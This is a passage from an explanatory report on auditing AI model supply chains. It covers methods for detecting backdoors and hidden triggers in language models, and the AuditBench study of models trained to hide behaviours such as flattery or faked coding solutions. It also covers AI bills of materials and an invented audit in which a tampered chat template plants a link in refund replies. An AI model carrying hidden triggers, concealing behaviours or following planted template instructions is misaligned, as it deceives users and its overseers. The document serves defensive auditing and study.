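Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a clean reference model. They train the reference to match the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour because the ordinary prompts don't trigger it. After training, the two models differ most on prompts related to the trigger. In one test model, the trigger was a person expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the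 largest difference, although none of its prompts was an exact trigger.

A third approach examines the suspect model's weights without running it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so Khilar looks for tokens that stand out compared with about five clean models made from the same base.

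Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler look-up. They added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | Likely triggers | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, and flagged none of 13 clean models |
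| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights and a clean reference model | A ranking of suspicious topics | Ranked relevant topics better than chance in all eight backdoored models |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | One token of the trigger | Correct for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models |
| Hughes and colleagues, look-up | The behaviour to look for and a list of candidates | A ranking of the candidates | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases |

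These results come from different models, so they can't be ranked against each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms in 13 clean models, but with so few models the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 21%. (The 3/n rule, which is less exact for small n, gives 23%.) Their scanner missed five models because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or to rank it among the top ten. It found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code, but the last step of that test measured insecure code specifically, so an auditor would have to suspect that behaviour beforehand. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised training data.

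The paper's own method works poorly for triggers that are random strings, because such strings have no related topics. The test was also easier because a few of the 518 groups were chosen for being close to a trigger. Each audit requires a fine-tuning run. The tested models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so nobody knows how well the method works on much larger ones.

Khilar tested models with well under a billion weights and showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also reviewed proofs that someone who directly constructs the weights of certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs may not apply to backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning, so better detectors are still possible.

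The look-up is the least realistic test because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. It also takes about 3.6 million answers per model. Many harmless tokens ranked highly too, because some models misbehave when almost any token is added. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Three other methods, which search for a trigger by adjusting the prompt step by step, never found the real one.

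Detectors for other kinds of model have similar trade-offs. *TokenScanner* (2026) catches 96.55% of backdoored adapters for image generators without knowing the trigger, but wrongly flags 10.95% of clean ones.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on this problem. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that searching for triggers worked better than analysing weights as models grew, but took more computing time. They call backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. They also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses by accident, so a detected trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

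If a scan finds a working trigger, the team should choose another model, because nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, the success rate of one type of backdoor fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A clean scan is weaker evidence, so the company should still limit the damage a bad answer can do, for instance by having staff read every draft before it goes out.

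### What inspecting a model's internals adds

Other tools try to interpret a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks them into patterns called features, which often correspond to a recognisable topic such as "government regulation". An auditor might then see what a model is reacting to even if its answer doesn't show it.

These tools work well when the auditor already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features detected the trigger but did not control the switch, so turning them off wouldn't necessarily stop it. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad behaviour and used internal features to work out what set it off. They succeeded with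 simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*AuditBench* (2026) is the broadest comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

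The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied text openings, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. This requires no access to the suspect model's internals.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In one case, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two tools that only varied the prompts.

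The agent was part of the problem, since it sometimes didn't follow up useful clues. When it investigated a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better. All the main results also come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours the researchers had deliberately added. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

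At the end of 2026, most teams would gain more from testing a wider range of prompts than from inspecting a model's internals. Inspection can suggest what to test next, but it can't show that a model is safe. The example company can't inspect its hosted model, because only the provider can see the activations.

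## Bills of materials for models

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable record of the facts a team needs to keep from a model audit, such as each model's commit, file hashes, base model and licence.

For the example project, an ordinary SBOM would list about 60 Python packages. An AIBOM would add the drafting, embedding and hosted models, and what the company knows about their origins. Friedman and Leiserson argue that an AIBOM must include or come with a full SBOM of the system, because a model still needs ordinary software to run, including the programs that connect it to other tools.

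Much of the information an AIBOM adds already appears in model cards, but publishers write those for human readers. In IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind the company's Granite models, explains that every provider writes its card differently, so a program needs special code to read them. A company with hundreds of AIBOMs in one format could use a single search to find every model under a non-commercial licence, or every model made from a particular base model.

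### What the G7 countries recommend

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of what an AIBOM should contain. Their name for it is "SBOM for AI". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted the contents into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date, signature and the tool that made it |
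| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, design and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's contents, source, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
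| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures, such as uptime |

That makes 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson give the number as 48.

The hosted model in the example project has no files to list, but the company can record it among the system-level properties, where the data-flow element covers outside services that the system calls. Another element covers what happens to the data, such as whether a provider logs the text it receives or uses it to improve a model.

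The models cluster is the most useful one for a model audit. These are its main elements:

| Element | What the record should contain | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | At least one standard identifier, such as a package URL (purl) | A purl without a commit doesn't identify exact files |
| Version | The producer's version, or a statement that it is unknown | Many publishers don't number their versions |
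| Hash value and algorithm | A hash of the weights or other model files | Suppliers may hash different files |
| Description | The model's abilities, known limitations and lineage | Programs can't reliably search free text |
| Training properties | A link to documentation about the training methods | The linked page may change or disappear |
| Licence | A link to the licence, and whether the weights, design, data or training are open | The base model's licence needs its own entry |

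The definition of the hash comes from ordinary software, where the hashed file is an executable. For models, the working group's examples include the weights, the model file and other related files. One supplier might hash only the weights, while another might include the tokenizer and chat template. Suppliers should name the file beside each hash, because recipients can't check a hash without knowing which file it belongs to.

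A model's lineage includes the model it was fine-tuned from and any model whose outputs were used to train it. Lineage has no element of its own. The working group puts it in the model description, along with the model's abilities and weaknesses. It is easier to search for in the metadata cluster, where the dependency relationship can mark one component as largely derived from another. A company could use both, adding a machine-readable link to the metadata and explaining the lineage in the description.

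A full entry in the datasets cluster would give the dataset's name and describe who contributed the data, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive material. For synthetic data, the entry would also describe the generation method. Since most publishers don't even name their datasets, a company using someone else's model will have to leave much of this cluster unknown.

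The working group also considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself, which would help a company judge the damage a compromised AI agent could do. The group left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through their safety rules.

Friedman and Leiserson welcome the list but doubt that it can serve as a minimum. They say that the elements are voluntary and that some, such as "security controls" and the properties of a model's inputs and outputs, are too open-ended for two organisations to fill in the same way. They also object that government experts wrote the list without the broad public process that produced the original SBOM minimum in 2021. In that process, software companies, open-source developers and security researchers agreed on what they could realistically supply.

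This criticism applies most to the descriptive elements. A supplier could answer the security-controls element with one word, "encryption", or with a 40-page report, and a customer could not easily compare the two. But a purl, a commit and a SHA-256 hash already have precise formats, so suppliers could start providing them without waiting for another agreement.

### What the general SBOM guidance leaves out

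CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026, replacing the 2021 minimum. Nine of the 17 data fields in the new minimum describe the SBOM itself, and eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, hash value, hash algorithm, licence and dependency relationships. The hash and licence fields are among ten additions since 2021.

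Seven of those eight component fields have a counterpart in the G7's models cluster, and the eighth, the dependency relationship, is in the metadata cluster. The models cluster adds a timestamp, a description, technical properties, input and output properties, training properties and links to outside documents. If a company already treats a model as a software component, these six elements are most of what the G7 list adds.

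The July guidance applies to all software, including AI software, but allows an SBOM to leave out "non-code files". A safetensors file contains only numbers and a header, so a company could reasonably decide that it isn't code and leave it out. A pickle file contains instructions, and a chat template is a short program, so the argument for including them is stronger. The guidance also allows an SBOM to include security-relevant files such as configurations, but doesn't discuss weights.

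Leaving model weights out of an SBOM would undermine one of its main uses. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. If listing weights is optional, a customer who hears about a malicious model can't conclude that they're unaffected just because the model isn't listed.

The guidance also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter meets this definition because it can't run without its base model. A quantized or fully fine-tuned model can run without its base model, so under a literal reading of the definition, an SBOM would not have to list it. The G7's definition avoids this problem because it includes components derived from other components.

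CISA wants one producer for each component, while the G7 group allows several for a model, such as the company that trained it and another that later fine-tuned it. For the drafting model, the clearest solution is probably two linked entries, one listing the third party as producer of the GGUF file and the other listing the laboratory as producer of the original.

Two parts of the July guidance would improve any AIBOM. Under the guidance, an SBOM should cover indirect as well as direct dependencies, whereas the 2021 version required only direct ones. It should also distinguish information its author doesn't know from information the author is withholding. The record has a gap if the maker of the drafting model doesn't know what data the laboratory used, but if the laboratory knows and won't say, a customer can ask why or choose another model.

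### Recording a model in CycloneDX or SPDX

The G7 and CISA lists set out what a record should contain, but not which file format to use. Two formats are widely used, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and Ecma International has adopted it as a standard. The Linux Foundation introduced SPDX in 2010 to make open-source licences easier to track.

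| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI | Since version 1.5, in 2023 | Since version 3.0, in 2024 |
| Model | A component of the type `machine-learning-model` | An AI package, with fields from the AI profile |
| Model card information | A structured section inside the component | Fields such as limitations, metrics and energy use |
| Training dataset | A data component or an entry in the model card section | A dataset package with a `trainedOn` link from the model |
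| Base model | An ancestor in the model's pedigree | A relationship between the two models |

CycloneDX and SPDX differ mainly in how they organise the information. CycloneDX can keep most facts about a model inside one component, which makes a short record easy to read. SPDX treats models, datasets and programs as separate items with named links between them, which suits a long lineage with many shared datasets.

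Safronov and colleagues criticise SPDX for treating datasets as ordinary files and not distinguishing training data from test data. This criticism seems to fit older versions better than version 3.0, which has a separate dataset profile and different links for training and testing. They also point out that neither format establishes a cryptographic link between a model and its training data. Both can store hashes, but putting a dataset's hash in the same file as a hash of the model's weights doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

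OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, whose first edition appeared in March 2026, recommends treating a model repository much like a software package. Here is a short record in that format for the invented embedding model:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-lab/ticket-embedder",
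      "version": "4b1f0c9e7a2d5863f1c0b7e94ad2386c5e0f9b17",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/ticket-embedder@4b1f0c9e7a2d5863f1c0b7e94ad2386c5e0f9b17",
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-lab/base-encoder"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
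          "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "example-lab/ticket-pairs" }]
        }
      },
      "components": [{
        "type": "file",
        "name": "model.safetensors",
        "hashes": [{
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "9f2c41d07be85a36c1e4f7089d3b62a5e8f01c7d4ab9365270ed18fc5b94a3e6"
        }]
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

The model's version is its commit identifier, because Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to number their releases. The `ancestors` entry names the base model, and the `components` entry gives the hash of one file. A fuller record would list the tokenizer, configuration and other files in the same way.

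A program can check the purl and the hash in this record immediately, by downloading the files and comparing the hash of the weights with the recorded one. It can't check the base model or the dataset as easily. If the publisher names the wrong one, the record is still valid CycloneDX.

The guide also allows a separate component for each quantized file. A GGUF repository often contains several versions of a model at different levels of precision, so a record that named only the drafting model's repository wouldn't show whether the company uses the 4-bit or the 8-bit file.

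Either format can work, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. CycloneDX is probably the easier starting point for models for now, because most of the AIBOM generators described below produce it.

### What EU law requires

Both lists of minimum elements are voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls its elements "not mandatory", and CISA's guidance creates no new requirements. A customer can still make either list part of a contract.

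The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software products on the EU market to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the direct dependencies. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but the authorities can ask to see it. The SBOM requirement applies from 11 December 2027, while the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents has applied since 11 September 2026.

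The Act doesn't require an AIBOM. It defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether an SBOM has to list a file of weights. If the example company sold its assistant in the EU as a program for customers to install, it would need an SBOM for the packages, and it would be safer to list the models too.

The EU's AI Act requires more information about models but doesn't prescribe a bill of materials. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or credit scoring, must write technical documentation. According to Friedman and Leiserson, this covers the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data sources and testing. An AIBOM could provide part of that documentation, but an ordinary written report could also meet the requirement.

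The Act originally set most duties for high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A supplier should confirm which date applies to its product before relying on a later one. An assistant that drafts replies to customers' tickets would probably not count as high-risk.

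Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. These providers must give information about a model to companies that build it into their own systems. The example company could ask the provider of its hosted model for this information and use it in the AIBOM. Publishers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, so the company may get less information from the laboratory that made the drafting model.

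### Where the tools get their information

OWASP's AIBOM Generator is an open-source tool for models on Hugging Face. Its developers introduced it at a security conference in 2025, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). A user enters a model's name, and the tool collects the model's Hugging Face metadata, model card and configuration files. It arranges them in the CycloneDX format and calculates a completeness score, which OWASP says measures how well the publisher documented the model. The tool makes scattered information easier to read but doesn't check whether the publisher's statements are correct.

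D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) developed a similar tool, ALOHA, which requests a model's metadata and model card from Hugging Face and copies the relevant parts into CycloneDX fields. It also looks up each dataset named in the metadata and adds a component for it, but it can't add datasets that the publisher left out.

The tool also has to find the right text in the model card, which is hard because few publishers follow Hugging Face's template of standard headings. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, D'Avino and colleagues found the heading "Model Details" in 1,808 cards, "Training Data" in 1,118 and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" in 572. Other publishers used their own headings, such as "how to use" or "limitations". A program that looks only for the template's headings will report information as missing even when a person could find it on the page.

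Container scanners such as Syft read the files a company ships, so Syft can confirm that an image contains a model file. A tool that starts from a model's name on the hub can't do this. However, Syft can't determine the model's origin from the file's header.

AIROM, another scanner, looks through a project's source code and model files and records where it found each model, down to the line of code. Its developer says a team can use these records to explain to an auditor why a model is on the list. The records would also help the team remove old entries and find forgotten ones. They would show that the code refers to a model, but not whether the model matches its publisher's description.

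A record made during training can provide stronger evidence. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, call model cards "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence" and propose a training platform that writes the record itself:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run their own code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings and software environment.
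3. It calculates a SHA-256 hash of each input and output file.
4. It puts the hashes into a signed statement that links the inputs to the outputs.
5. It creates a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to this statement, and signs that too.

Anyone who receives the dataset or the model can compare its hash with the one in the record. If the hashes match and the platform is trustworthy, the record shows that this dataset was used to build this model. A developer can make the same claim in a model card, but readers can't check it from the card alone.

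Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Very large datasets would take longer to hash, but that time would still be short compared with weeks of training.

The main drawback is limited flexibility. The prototype supports only certain tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and engineers can't use their own training scripts. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose this restriction because someone who could run arbitrary code on the platform could also falsify the record. Most developers of large models write their own training code, so they couldn't use the platform in its present form. The researchers call it a proof of concept and suggest that special hardware could later isolate custom code without weakening the record.

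Buyers would also have to trust whoever runs the platform and protects its signing key. The researchers imagine a government consumer-protection agency backing such a service. The platform can accurately record a poisoned or biased dataset without detecting the problem. The record starts with the files the engineer uploads, so it doesn't show where an existing base model came from.

Safronov and colleagues' Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) framework covers more of a model's life, with separate signed records for datasets, training code, weights, configuration and the software that runs the finished model. Each record refers to the ones before it, so an auditor can trace a model back to its data and code. The training code's record also links to known vulnerabilities. If a library turns out to have a flaw, a company can find the models it trained with that library as well as the programs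 that still use it.

TAIBOM's records are only as reliable as the people who sign them, because it doesn't depend on one platform to monitor training. As with signed models, a signature would reveal later tampering with a dataset, but not poisoned examples that were already in it. The TAIBOM paper warns that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. It also leaves open how to withdraw trust from every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be bad, and how to sign datasets too large to hash in full.

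IBM, which develops the Granite 4.0 models, has published information about them and their datasets in JSON. IBM calls this a first step towards a full AIBOM and says that most of the remaining information already exists inside the company. IBM knows far more about Granite than a tool could extract from Hugging Face, but customers still have to trust IBM's account of the contents.

| Tool or example | Main source of information | What it can confirm |
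|---|---|---|
| OWASP AIBOM Generator | Hugging Face metadata, model card and configuration | Whether certain fields have an entry |
| ALOHA | Hugging Face metadata and model card | Nothing beyond what the publisher wrote |
| Syft | Files in a folder or container image | That a model file is present |
| AIROM | A project's code and files | Where the project refers to a model |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's own observation of training | Which input files produced which model |
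| TAIBOM | Signed records from the people who make each part | Who signed a part, and whether it has changed |
| IBM's Granite 4.0 disclosures | IBM's internal records | That IBM made the statements |

A team could combine several of these. In the example project, a container scan could detect the drafting model in the image, a generator could copy the third party's description of it, and the team could then add its own hash and the results of its lineage check. The team should record the source of each entry so that readers can tell which information it checked and which it copied.

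### What 97,940 generated AIBOMs contained

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

The score has five categories. For each one, the generator calculates the share of fields that have an entry and multiplies it by the category's weight. The averages in the study give this result:

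| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The generator then takes off 5% if five or more important fields are missing. There are larger penalties for critical fields, of 10% for two or three missing and 20% for four or more. Applying only the 5% penalty to the average gives:

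57.00 × 0.95 ≈ 54.2

This is very close to the reported 54.31, so almost all the models probably received the 5% penalty and few received a larger one. The lowest score in the study, 46.6, also fits a 5% penalty, because the lowest results in each category add up to 49.1 points, and 49.1 × 0.95 ≈ 46.6.

Much of the score has little to do with a model's documentation. The required fields include the format name and the record's serial number, which the generator supplies, so every model receives 20 points for them. Nearly every model also receives the same 8 points for metadata, because the tool almost always fills in the purpose and supplier and leaves the other three fields empty. A badly documented model can therefore score in the high forties, and the gap between the worst and best models is only about 22 points.

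The individual fields are more informative:

| Field | AIBOMs with an entry |
|---|---|
| Package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% |

The zeros can't accurately describe Hugging Face. In the earlier count by D'Avino and colleagues, 587 of the 10,000 most downloaded models had the heading "intended uses & limitations" and 1,045 had one for evaluation. Some of those sections may be empty, but surely not all, so the generator must have missed this information or put it elsewhere. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts text may affect which fields appear.

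The average of 19.5% for model cards therefore reflects both poor documentation and an imperfect tool, and the study can't separate the two. Among models that named both a dataset and a research paper, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that named neither. The same tool processed both groups, so the gap is probably at least partly due to how well publishers documented their models.

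### Why a high score doesn't mean an accurate record

The score counts every field that isn't empty, even if it contains only placeholder text. Almost every AIBOM in the study had a model description, but Erfan and colleagues found more than placeholder text in only 211 of the 97,940 (0.2%). A filled description field therefore almost always gave users no information about the model.

Even a detailed entry can be false. If a publisher writes that a model was trained only on licensed text, the generator can copy this into the AIBOM and raise the score, whether or not it is true. A generator that relied on model cards would probably have given the fake Privacy Filter repository about the same score as OpenAI's original, because the fake copied the original's card. The purl would show a different account name, but a user would have to notice it.

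Many of the 269 models that tied for the highest score were quantized copies in GGUF format, often of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Someone who quantizes a popular model can reuse its documentation, so the copy can score as well as a carefully documented original. The score does not indicate whether that person changed the weights in other ways.

The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted also omit the base model and a hash of the weights. An auditor needs the first to trace a model's origin and the second to confirm that the company has the right file. A company could score 68 without recording either, and a team that recorded both but skipped the ethical and environmental fields might score less.

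Generators could reduce some of these problems by flagging placeholder text, checking that a named dataset exists, and comparing the model's licence with its base model's. They could also mark each entry as copied, measured or signed, so that readers can see how many entries are supported only by the publisher's claims, which a single completeness score doesn't show.

### The argument that AIBOMs are only paperwork

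Critics have good reasons to expect that AIBOMs will become documents that companies produce and nobody reads. Companies already request SBOMs mainly to satisfy regulations and often have no clear way to use them. AIBOMs have even less immediate use, because there is no good advisory database for models. If a tool only copies the model card, the resulting file adds no information. A completeness score could make matters worse by rewarding publishers for filling fields with vague text.

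Publishers don't seem eager either. For *Are AIBOMs Welcome?* (2026), Nocera, Romano and colleagues wrote AIBOMs for popular Hugging Face repositories and offered them to the owners in 278 pull requests (proposals to change a repository). The owners accepted few of them, even though the work was already done. Individuals were more willing than organisations, and opinions in the discussions were mixed. The owners who didn't accept may not have objected to AIBOMs, since many people ignore proposals from strangers and few members of the community engaged with the researchers at all.

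Friedman and Leiserson worry that without an agreed minimum, companies will either invest too little or collect large amounts of data that do little to reduce risk. A supplier asked to provide all 50 G7 elements might spend days describing a dataset's statistical properties for a customer who only wanted to know which model the product used.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can be useful even if it contains no new information, because people can search it. A company that had recorded the hash of every model file it used could have checked all its products for November's five malicious GGUF models in minutes. With only model cards, it would first have had to find out which models it used. The same search would help if a publisher changed a licence or a laboratory withdrew a base model.

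An AIBOM can also show what information is missing. A missing section on training data is easy to overlook in a model card, but a buyer who sees an AIBOM entry marked "withheld by supplier" can ask about it. An AIBOM generated by a system that monitored the training also contains evidence that no model card can provide, although such systems are still prototypes.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts part of the objection, stating that an SBOM for AI isn't enough by itself and that companies have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and other tools. Until better tools exist for models, the objection seems right about long descriptions that a generator copies from a model card, but much weaker about the few fields that a company can search or check.

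The example company could reasonably start with the purl and commit, a hash for every file, the base model, the licence and the known datasets. The hosted model's entry needs the provider, exact model name and retirement date instead. The build system can refresh most of these entries whenever the product changes, so keeping them current takes little work. If customers later ask for other G7 elements, the company can add them and ask what decision each one will help the customers make.

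## A full audit of one example project

The company in the example project now wants to launch its support assistant, and a five-person team with no security specialist has to audit it first. All the findings, scores and working times in this audit are invented.

### Ranking the dependencies by exposure

The team first ranks its dependencies so it can spend the most time where a problem could do the most damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends judging a model together with its application and the authority it has. A model that can issue refunds needs a closer look than the same model drafting replies for staff to read. In the survey's definition, exposure depends on how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. Anyone can send the company a ticket, so all three models may read text from strangers.

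The components differ more in what they can reach, who published them and how easily the team can replace them:

| Rank | Component | What it can reach | Who published it | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting model | The first reply to every ticket | A third party the team doesn't know | Easy, because the laboratory's original is available |
| 2 | Packages | Everything the program can reach, including the ticket archive and the provider's access key | Mostly well-known projects | Usually easy |
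| 3 | Hosted model | The text of difficult tickets, and the replies to them | An established provider | Hard, because the team would have to test another model and rewrite its instructions |
| 4 | Embedding model | The choice of past tickets that the program finds | A small laboratory | Moderate, because the program would have to convert the whole archive again |

The packages have more access to the system than any model, but many people use and watch the well-known ones. The third party's GGUF file ranks first because possibly nobody except its maker has examined it. The embedding model ranks last but still needs an audit. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that an attacker who poisons an embedding model could make a search return wrong or harmful results for particular queries.

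### The order of the checks

The team spends two hours listing its models, because every other check needs the list. It then works from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

| Check | Working time (invented) |
|---|---|
| Scan the packages and model files, and compare the chat template with the laboratory's | 30 minutes |
| Check hashes and signatures, and look for warnings on the hub | 2 hours |
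| Trace base models, datasets and licences | 1 day |
| Run the acceptance tests | 3 days |

The questions for the hosted model's provider go out on the first morning, since the answers may take weeks.

If one failed check is enough to reject a component, and the checks fail independently, the quickest order on average starts with the lowest ratio of time to chance of rejection. Suppose comparing a template takes 10 minutes and rejects one model in 20, while the acceptance tests take 1,440 minutes and reject one in four:

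Template: 10 / 0.05 = 200 minutes per rejection

Acceptance tests: 1,440 / 0.25 = 5,760 minutes per rejection

The template check should come first, although it rejects fewer models. This order saves only about 70 minutes per model on average, so safety is the stronger reason for it. The acceptance tests load the model, and the team should check the files before loading it.

### The packages: accepted after upgrades

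Pip-audit lists 61 packages and reports three flaws. Upgrading a web library removes two of them. The third is in a function for reading image files, and no released version fixes it. The assistant never calls that function, so the team records this in a VEX statement and schedules a check for a fix in 30 days. Pip-audit skips the GPU build of PyTorch, so an engineer looks it up by hand and finds no flaws. The program that runs the drafting model is four months old and needs an upgrade.

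The team accepts the packages once it has made both upgrades. It keeps the lock file, the dated scan results, the VEX statement and a note of the manual lookup.

### The drafting model: rejected and replaced

The third party's file has no extra data after the weights, but its chat template has one line that isn't in the laboratory's original. If a ticket contains the word "refund", the line tells the model to add a link to a website that belongs to neither the laboratory nor the company.

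The team rejects the file without testing it further and reports it to the hub. The assistant isn't live yet, so no customer has received the link. The team keeps the file's hash, a copy of the added line and the name of the engineer who found it. The build system will block any file with that hash, in case a colleague later downloads the same model.

The engineers then download the laboratory's original model, verify its signature and quantize it themselves, which takes half a day. The laboratory's licence allows commercial use. In the acceptance test, staff accept 278 of 300 drafts (92.7%), and none promises a false refund. The model gives a harmful answer to one of 200 forbidden requests, and three of 200 hidden instructions succeed. The unquantized original is at most one percentage point better on any part of the test.

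The new copy passes, so the team accepts it. With 300 tickets, the rate of false promises could still be as high as 1%, and staff will continue to read every draft. The team doesn't search for hidden triggers, and it records this so that nobody assumes a search was done and found nothing. It also keeps the signature check, the quantization settings, the new file's hash and all the test answers with their grades.

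### The embedding model: accepted with conditions

The code gives the embedding model's name without a revision, and the repository contains both a pickle file and a safetensors file. The model card names a base model whose page has no licence. In a test with 200 tickets, the program finds a useful past ticket among its first five results 91% of the time, above the 85% pass mark.

The team accepts the model on four conditions:

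1. The code must give the full commit and load only the safetensors file.
2. The setting that allows remote code must stay off.
3. The company must keep its own copy of the files, with their hashes.
4. The laboratory must confirm the base model's licence in writing before the launch. If it doesn't, the team will switch to another embedding model.

The evidence consists of the commit, the hashes, the search results and the correspondence about the licence. The fourth condition has an owner and a deadline because, if nobody followed it up, the acceptance would in effect be unconditional.

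### The hosted model: accepted with an unknown

The program uses an alias for the hosted model, so an engineer replaces the alias with a dated snapshot. The model passes the acceptance test. The provider keeps ticket text for 30 days and doesn't train on it, but won't say which datasets it used to train the model. The team records the training data as "withheld by supplier".

One question has no answer at all. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors state how being unable to examine an outside component limits their conclusion, and the team does this in its record:

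| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the hosted model have a hidden trigger? |
| Answer | Unknown |
| Reason | The team can't search for unknown triggers without the weights, and the provider reports no test for them |
| Effect on the conclusion | The test results apply only to inputs like the ones tested |
| Limits on the damage | The model has no tools, and staff approve every reply |
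| Next review | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the provider publishes a test |

Published advice differs on whether a team may use a model like this. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* tells staff not to proceed if they can't trace where a model came from and what it was trained on. The checklist is for open-source models, yet this rule would exclude most of the popular ones, since publishers seldom name their datasets. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, allows poorly documented models if the operator justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds protective measures. The operator must also share the written justification with users, in this case the support staff.

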